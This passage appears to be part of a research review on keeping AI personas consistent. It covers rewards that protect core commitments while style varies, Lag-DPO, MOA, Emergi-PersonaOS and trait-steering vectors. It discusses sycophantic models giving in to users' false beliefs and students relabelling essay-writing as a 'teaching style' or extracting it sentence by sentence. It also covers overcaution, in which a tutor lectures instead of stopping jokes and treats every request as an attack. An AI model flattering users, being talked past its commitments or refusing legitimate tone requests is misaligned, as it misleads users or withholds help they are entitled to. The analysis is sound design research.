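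The cause seems to lie in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. Several old values can attract more attention than the single current one. Mentioning an old value can make this worse, even when the user says it is out of date. Moving such a reminder closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, though GPT-4o gave none in either position. So a user who writes "I used to be vegetarian" could lead a small model to suggest vegetarian meals again.

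Larger models fail when there are many updates to track. Guo and colleagues gave logs of 2,048 operations to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 and asked about the final state. The models answered 9 and 18 of 40 questions correctly, respectively. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a short snapshot of the final state instead. This supports keeping an explicit record of current preferences, as CORE does, instead of relying on the model to reconstruct them from the conversation.

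*STALE* (2026) supports the same approach. Its benchmark has 400 scenarios in which something the user says indirectly invalidates an earlier memory. Models that recognized a memory as outdated didn't always act on the new information, and they were easily misled by questions that assumed the old facts. A system that resolved conflicts when writing to memory did substantially better. But if the system misses a change, the outdated record will affect every later reply until someone corrects it.

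## Rewards that protect core commitments and let style vary

Even an up-to-date profile can make a model rigid if the model is rewarded for expressing every line of it in every reply. A developer could instead require only the core commitments in every reply and score everything else by whether it suits the situation. The case for this reward is mostly theoretical, because the closest existing training methods lack either the fixed core or the link between style and situation.

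### The joking tutor, scored twice

In this constructed example, a tutor's profile says that it is witty and that it makes students do their own work. A student writes, "Stop joking, I have an exam tomorrow. How do I do question 4?" A plain adherence reward might pay the share of the profile's two traits that the reply shows. The alternative pays

reward = C × (0.5 + 0.5 × F)

C is 1 if the reply keeps every core commitment and 0 if it breaks any. F runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the style fits the request. The only core commitment here is making students do their own work.

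| Tutor's reply | Plain adherence | Core commitments, then fit |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a pun, then guides her through question 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Guides her through question 4 without jokes | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Opens with a pun, then gives the finished answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gives the finished answer without jokes | 0 | 0 |

Under plain adherence, the tutor gets the highest reward by ignoring the student's request, and dropping the jokes lowers its reward as much as doing her work for her. The other reward reverses the order of the first two replies and gives the last two zero. If the student had opened with a pun, F would be high for a joking reply, so the tutor wouldn't learn to be solemn with everyone.

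Multiplying by C prevents good style from making up for a broken commitment, as it can in a weighted sum. Suppose a profile has one commitment and four style traits, all weighted 0.2. Under a weighted sum, a reply that breaks the commitment but matches every style trait scores 0.8, while one that keeps the commitment but misses two style traits scores only 0.6.

The multiplication also amplifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly reports a breach 5% of the time for each commitment, and the errors are independent, a faultless reply scores zero about 10% of the time with two commitments and 40% of the time with ten. A long list of core commitments would therefore add so much noise to the reward that differences in style would be hard to detect.

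The style judge also needs to see the conversation, unlike the judge in Abdulhai et al., which received only the profile and one line. The style judge must also determine how long a request applies. "Stop joking, I have an exam tomorrow" probably applies only until the exam is over, while "I find your jokes annoying" continues to apply.

### One tolerance for each trait

Lagrangian partially-ordered DPO (Lag-DPO) addresses part of this problem by stopping a model from gaining one trait at the expense of another. In *Dual Optimal*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed it to fix the "evasive servant", an assistant that agrees with users' mistaken beliefs and uses disclaimers to avoid taking a position. They train four traits: anti-sycophancy (pushing back on a false premise with evidence), trustworthiness (admitting uncertainty), empathy and creativity.

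Each training example has one good reply and two to four bad ones. Language models wrote the replies, making each bad one fail on a single trait, and four graduate students checked them. The model can learn what empathy adds from a bad reply that is cold but otherwise fine, but not from one that is bad in every way.

Lag-DPO computes a separate preference loss for each trait d:

L_d = −log σ(β × [G(good reply) − G(bad reply for d)])

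G is the log of the ratio between the reply's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the frozen original. β is a scaling constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, every G is 0, so σ is 0.5 and each loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the good reply becomes more probable relative to the bad one.

Ordinary DPO with several bad replies averages these losses, so a large gain on one trait can hide a loss on another. Lag-DPO gives each trait a tolerance, ε_d, and a multiplier, λ_d, which starts at 0. The model minimizes

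sum over traits of (1 + λ_d) × L_d − sum over traits of λ_d × ε_d

and after each step the multiplier changes by

λ_d ← λ_d + 0.01 × (L_d − ε_d), kept between 0 and 10

When a trait's loss is above its tolerance, its multiplier rises and the trait counts for more in the next step. When the loss is below, the multiplier shrinks back towards 0. The second sum in the objective doesn't affect the model's weights directly, but the rule for updating the multipliers follows from it. (The paper's step-by-step listing of the algorithm uses a different rule, under which multipliers can only rise, and it isn't clear which one the experiments used.)

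Wang and colleagues set every tolerance to 0.5, a modest requirement that a trait meets once σ rises from 50% to about 61%. A tolerance of 0.8 is above the starting loss of 0.69, so a multiplier would rise only if its trait got noticeably worse than at the start. In the experiments, trustworthiness collapsed with that setting. A tolerance of 0 can never be met, and using it improved trustworthiness much less than the default did and left anti-sycophancy slightly below its level before training.

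### How traits trade off in training

The researchers first looked for trade-offs using prompts alone. They told GPT-4o to emphasize one trait at a time and scored its replies on all four. Anti-sycophancy and creativity rose most when emphasized and fell most when another trait was emphasized instead. Accuracy on general tasks stayed about the same.

Training also produced trade-offs. They compared two released versions of Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and found that the one with general preference training was more trustworthy and empathetic but less creative and less willing to challenge a user. Their own experiments are more informative because they trained the same two small models on the same data with different methods. Two LLM judges answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, and a statistical model adjusted the scores for each judge's strictness and each question's difficulty.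 Higher scores are better.

| Model and training | Anti-sycophancy | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | −2.8 | −2.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO with averaged losses | −4.8 | −6.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Lag-DPO | 5.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 1.9 | −2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, DPO with averaged losses | 15.2 | −3.4 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
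| Qwen3-4B, Lag-DPO | 14.5 | 13.1 | 4.9 | 4.0 |

With averaged losses, the Llama model became much more creative but less honest about users' mistakes and about its own uncertainty. Lag-DPO improved all four traits in both models. It wasn't the best method for every trait, but on Llama it was the only one of the eight methods tested that left all four scores above zero. On Qwen, two other methods also did.

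The sizes of these scores are hard to interpret. By the scale's definition, a model that scores 5 should pass a typical question about 99% of the time, but five larger models that scored between 4.5 and 12.1 passed only 66% to 79% of questions. The order of the methods is probably more reliable than the gaps between their scores.

The mechanism also looks too weak to explain the results. With 1,331 training examples, batches of 16 and three passes through the data, the model gets about 250 updates. If a trait's loss stayed at its starting value, its multiplier would end at only about 0.5, and the trait would count for one and a half times its normal weight. That alone seems unlikely to have moved Qwen's trustworthiness from −3.4 to 13.1. Some losses may have risen far above their starting value, or the outcome may vary a lot between training runs, which the reported errors don't capture.

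Wang and colleagues also tested the Qwen model on questions where the user states a wrong opinion. The original model gave in 87.2% of the time and the Lag-DPO model 54.2%, while none of the other methods got below 87%. The Lag-DPO model also refused more harmful requests, 64.3% compared with 38%, and still answered 98% of harmless ones. These figures need some caution, because a leftover drafting line before the table refers to "actual numbers filled in", which suggests that the text was automatically generated. The user was wrong in every opinion question, so the test can't show whether the model still accepts valid corrections.

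Lag-DPO treats the four traits alike, but its formula could separate core traits from surface ones because each trait can have its own tolerance. A developer could give the tutor a tolerance of 0.1 for making students do their own work, which requires a σ of about 0.90, and 0.6 for wit, which requires only 0.55. A loose tolerance would still push the tutor towards wit in every conversation, but less strongly. To teach it when to stop joking, the training pairs would have to mark the sober reply as better after a request like the student's and the joking reply as better elsewhere. Because the tolerance limits only the average loss, the tutor could also stay within it and still occasionally write a student's essay.

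### Several rewards for one character

In *MOA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to address the same conflict in role-playing models. GPT-4o scored each reply on basic dialogue (understanding the user and staying coherent), persona knowledge (facts that fit the character) and style compliance (the character's way of speaking). These criteria can conflict. For example, a long answer in bullet points tends to score well on knowledge but doesn't match how most characters talk.

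Adding up the scores hides such conflicts. In the researchers' example, three replies score (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) on the three qualities. Each totals 2, so ordinary training reinforces them equally, even when the model most needs to improve on the first quality and the last reply fails at it. MOA records the recent average scores for each quality and fits a straight line through them to predict the next value. The quality that beats its prediction by the most becomes the "pivot" and gets the most weight. If the first quality is the pivot and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the three replies score 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. MOA then ignores replies with a high total but a poor score on the pivot.

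This choice of pivot would be a poor fit for a core commitment. MOA concentrates on whatever is improving fastest, on the theory that it is easiest to learn at that point, rather than on whatever is falling short, as Lag-DPO does. If the tutor's jokes were improving quickly and its refusals to write essays weren't, MOA would put more weight on the jokes.

In a side experiment, Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on each reward alone. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.66 out of 1 on following instructions over several turns and 0.88 on instruction priority, a test of which instruction to follow when several apply. Training on style compliance alone lowered these scores to 0.39 and 0.35. Training on basic dialogue alone didn't cause this loss. This is direct evidence that rewarding a character's style can make a model worse at doing what users ask.

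Training on all three rewards with MOA avoided the loss in Qwen but not in Llama:

| Model and training | Style compliance | Instructions over several turns | Instruction priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, supervised only | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B, then MOA | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised only | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, then MOA | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

The Llama model achieved near-perfect style but dropped on both measures of instruction following. Its average over the whole benchmark still rose from 0.61 to 0.71, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop.

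MOA also aims for more varied replies. After supervised training, the model's replies varied so little that raising the randomness of its sampling barely helped. MOA therefore has the model think in character before replying, and adds one reply by GPT-4o to each group of 16. These two changes raised Qwen's average score on PersonaGym to 4.70 out of 5, compared with 4.58 after supervised training and 4.34 after ordinary GRPO. The full method scored 4.75.

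However, these scores measure quality, not variety, so they don't show whether the model repeated itself less. In one printed example, the trained model plays a 17-year-old robotics enthusiast from New Zealand explaining neural networks. It opens with "Whoa, guys!", says it is "super stoked", and laughs at its own joke about a robot brain. This is livelier than the earlier model's lecture, but a style reward can turn such markers into habits, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. Testing whether the model overuses them would require a long conversation.

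### Lasting traits and the current state

*Emergi-PersonaOS* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates a character's lasting traits from its current behavior, which neither Lag-DPO nor MOA does. It does this without training a model, by keeping two records. The "beliefs" hold the character's lasting identity, motives and personality traits, and the "state" describes how each of these currently shows. Before each reply, a language model updates the state from the beliefs, the previous state, relevant memories and what has just happened. The beliefs can't change during a turn. For instance, if a task runs into trouble, a character may start asking colleagues for help while its beliefs still describe someone who values independence.

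For the tutor, "witty" would stay in the beliefs while the state recorded that the student wants no jokes before her exam. The jokes could return afterwards without anyone having to restore them. Wit is a lasting trait but a surface feature, so a system that protected traits just because they last would wrongly protect it. *Emergi-PersonaOS* partly solves this by also marking whether each entry may be modified, so a developer could lock the commitment about students' own work.

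A change to the beliefs needs enough evidence, must comply with the modification rules and must leave no serious conflict unresolved. It also has to pass a test in which the system runs copies of the old and new character through the same situations, including some where the change shouldn't make a difference. In effect, the test checks for rigidity and overreach before the system adopts the new profile.

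Fu and colleagues demonstrated the system on dialogue from the television series *Young Sheldon*. They built the character from the first season and reviewed it after each of the other six. In one revision, the boy learned to accept some family decisions for the time being while still stating his case. In a scene where his mother is too upset to drive him to his university classes, the old version argued with her and the revised version stopped arguing. In tests of that revision, the rating for showing the intended change rose from 0.43 to 0.96 out of 1.

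The evaluation compared the full system only with cut-down versions of itself. The full system averaged 4.48 out of 5 for the quality of the character's replies, compared with 2.77 for a version that saw only the dialogue and 4.45 for one whose profile never changed after the first season. As with *PHASE-Tree*, slow profile updates added very little to the quality of ordinary replies. All six reviews ended in a revision, so the run did not test whether the system could leave a character unchanged when it should. One language model played the character, wrote the reference decisions and did the scoring, with no human raters.

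*PERSONA* adjusts style inside the model without retraining it. For each end of the five standard personality dimensions, such as outgoing and solitary, the researchers prompted a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and took the difference between its average internal activations. They add this difference, the trait vector v, back while the model writes:

h ← h + α × v

Here h is the activations at one layer and α sets the strength, with negative values suppressing the trait. Before each reply, the model reads the character description and the latest message and chooses a strength from −2 to 2 for each dimension. The system ignores values from −0.5 to 0.5 and adds up the rest. The profile never changes, and the adjustment lasts for one reply.

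On PERSONA-EVOLVE, the researchers' own benchmark of characters whose moods change, an LLM judge preferred the adjusted replies 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. The gain was mostly in personality. For the depth and relevance of the information, the judge preferred the adjusted replies 48% to 61% of the time, close to chance.

One example shows why this method would need a protected core. To make Marcus, an overwhelmed food-truck owner, sound frazzled, the system turned down his conscientiousness. That works for Marcus, but a tutor made to sound relaxed in the same way might also check its answers less carefully. Carelessness is easy to bring out. On a scale from 0 to 100, one model's carelessness rose from 2.8 to 83.8 at a strength of 1, whereas self-interest, which conflicts with safety training, reached only 20.8 at a strength of 2. The model's earlier training thus protects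 some values, but those values were not chosen for a tutor.

Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Behavior-Adaptive Conversational Agents*, propose an assistant that would vary even more, choosing both a role, such as planner, cheerleader or tutor, and how strongly to express its personality. It might drop the small talk for an urgent medical reminder and become more encouraging when someone is trying to build a habit. They cite their own earlier study, in which people preferred a moderate amount of personality to a lot or a little. They report no experiment testing the proposal, and they don't specify anything that has to stay the same when the role changes.

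### Developers' written rules

Anthropic draws a similar line in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out its intentions for its model Claude. It wants Claude to adapt its tone to the setting and to take on other voices when someone legitimately requests it, as a good actor would, while its underlying values and personality stay the same. Personality is thus fixed along with values instead of being treated as style, and only its expression varies, much like beliefs and state in *Emergi-PersonaOS*.

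The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec sort rules by who may override them. Nobody using the model can override the top-level rules, but a user's request, or even hints in the context, can override defaults about style. The Model Spec also says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question.

Such documents describe what the companies want, which isn't always what training produces. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, but says in *Claude's new constitution*, the post that introduced it, that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. Anthropic also argues there that good values are more likely to take hold if the reasons behind the intentions are explained. If that is right, explaining the reasons should help with the tutor as well. A model that knows the jokes are there to keep students interested can work out that they have no purpose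 the night before an exam, which it couldn't do from the word "witty".

### Who decides what is core

A reward that protects core commitments works well only if those commitments are well chosen. Suppose a company lists always being upbeat as a core commitment for its support assistant. A subdued reply to a customer who is closing her late husband's account would then break that commitment. This is the same rigidity as before, and multiplying by C makes it worse because the reply gets zero reward, however good it is otherwise.

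One workable way to tell a core commitment from a surface feature is to ask who would be harmed if the assistant dropped it. If a banking assistant stops checking identities, other customers could lose money, so no single customer should be able to waive the check. If a support assistant stops being upbeat with a grieving customer, the harm is to the company's image, and the customer's needs matter more. By this test, most of what companies call brand voice is a surface feature.

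The tutor's commitment to withholding full solutions is harder to classify. An adult learning algebra for pleasure harms nobody by asking for the full solution, and the tutor seems to have little reason to refuse her. A school that provides the same tutor to its pupils has good reason to insist on the commitment, because grades are supposed to reflect the pupils' own work. The commitment is therefore core for the school and adjustable for the adult. The profile should record who can release the tutor from it, as in "gives full solutions only if the school allows it", and the judge should see that condition when it scores the reply.

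The reward doesn't protect commitments left off the list, so training may remove one if dropping it improves the style score. Developers can't foresee everything, so a short list of commitments for one persona would still need the model's general training in honesty and safety to cover the gaps.

### When tone carries a value

Some traits are hard to classify as style or commitment because the style helps uphold a commitment. Suppose a profile describes a blunt writing coach, and a student asks it to be gentler. The student is entitled to that, but the coach might change "the argument in your second section doesn't work" to "your second section could use a little polish", which softens the tone but also makes the assessment false.

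In the comparison of the Tulu 2 models, empathy rose while willingness to challenge users fell. A reward for gentleness alone might well make the coach less willing to challenge users too.

A judge could separate the two by listing the problems that the blunt version identifies, then checking that a gentle version tells the student about all of them and how serious they are. "You've got good material here, but the second section assumes what it's trying to prove, so I'd rewrite it before you hand this in" passes the check, and the version about polish fails. Under the reward in the tutor example, honesty would count towards C and gentleness towards F. The judge needs to compare meanings, because one that looks for harsh words as a sign of honesty would penalize both gentle versions.

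Humour also makes it hard to separate honesty from style, because a joke often consists of saying something untrue. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi describes a personal code that permits a harmless falsehood for the sake of a good joke, provided that the truth comes out within a few minutes. He treats playing a character as a separate case, using Anthropic's term "performative assertions". His rule for jokes seems reasonable for a tutor too. A tutor who jokes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because of the catering should make sure, before the lesson moves on, that the students know it isn't true. A student who is tired or reading in her second language may not notice the joke, so the tutor's honesty sometimes depends on getting the style right.

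### Calling a commitment a style

If users learn that the tutor will change its style but not its commitments, some will present a request to break a commitment as a style preference. A student might write, "I prefer a hands-on teaching style, so please demonstrate by writing the whole essay." A single judge that scores everything by how well it fits the request may reward the tutor for writing the essay.

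The judge can avoid the trick by looking at what the reply does, whatever the student calls it. If she ends up with a finished essay she didn't write, the tutor has broken the commitment. Separate judges would help, one to check the commitments against the profile and one to score style using the student's stated preferences. The first judge would still need some context, since a teacher may legitimately ask for a sample essay to show the class, but it should look for evidence of the person's role and not accept a new label for the same request.

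A patient student can avoid the label. She asks for a shorter hint, then for an example of an opening sentence, then for an example of the next one. Each request is about length or form, and each reply is reasonable teaching when read alone, but after 20 example sentences the tutor has written her a 20-sentence essay. Only a judge that reads the whole conversation would notice, so a developer should check the core commitments over the session as well as in each reply.

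Models can also mistake a matter of style for a core commitment. A tutor trained to defend its commitments might answer "stop joking" with a speech about how humour is an essential part of who it is. To prevent both errors, the training data would need two kinds of pairs with similar-looking requests. In some, the user would ask the model to break a commitment but make it sound like a matter of taste, and the better reply would decline. In others, the user would make an ordinary request about tone, perhaps bluntly, and the better reply would comply. With only the first kind, the tutor would probably learn to treat every request as an attack. CORE's reward for updating user profiles is similarly balanced, penalizing needless and missed updates about equally.
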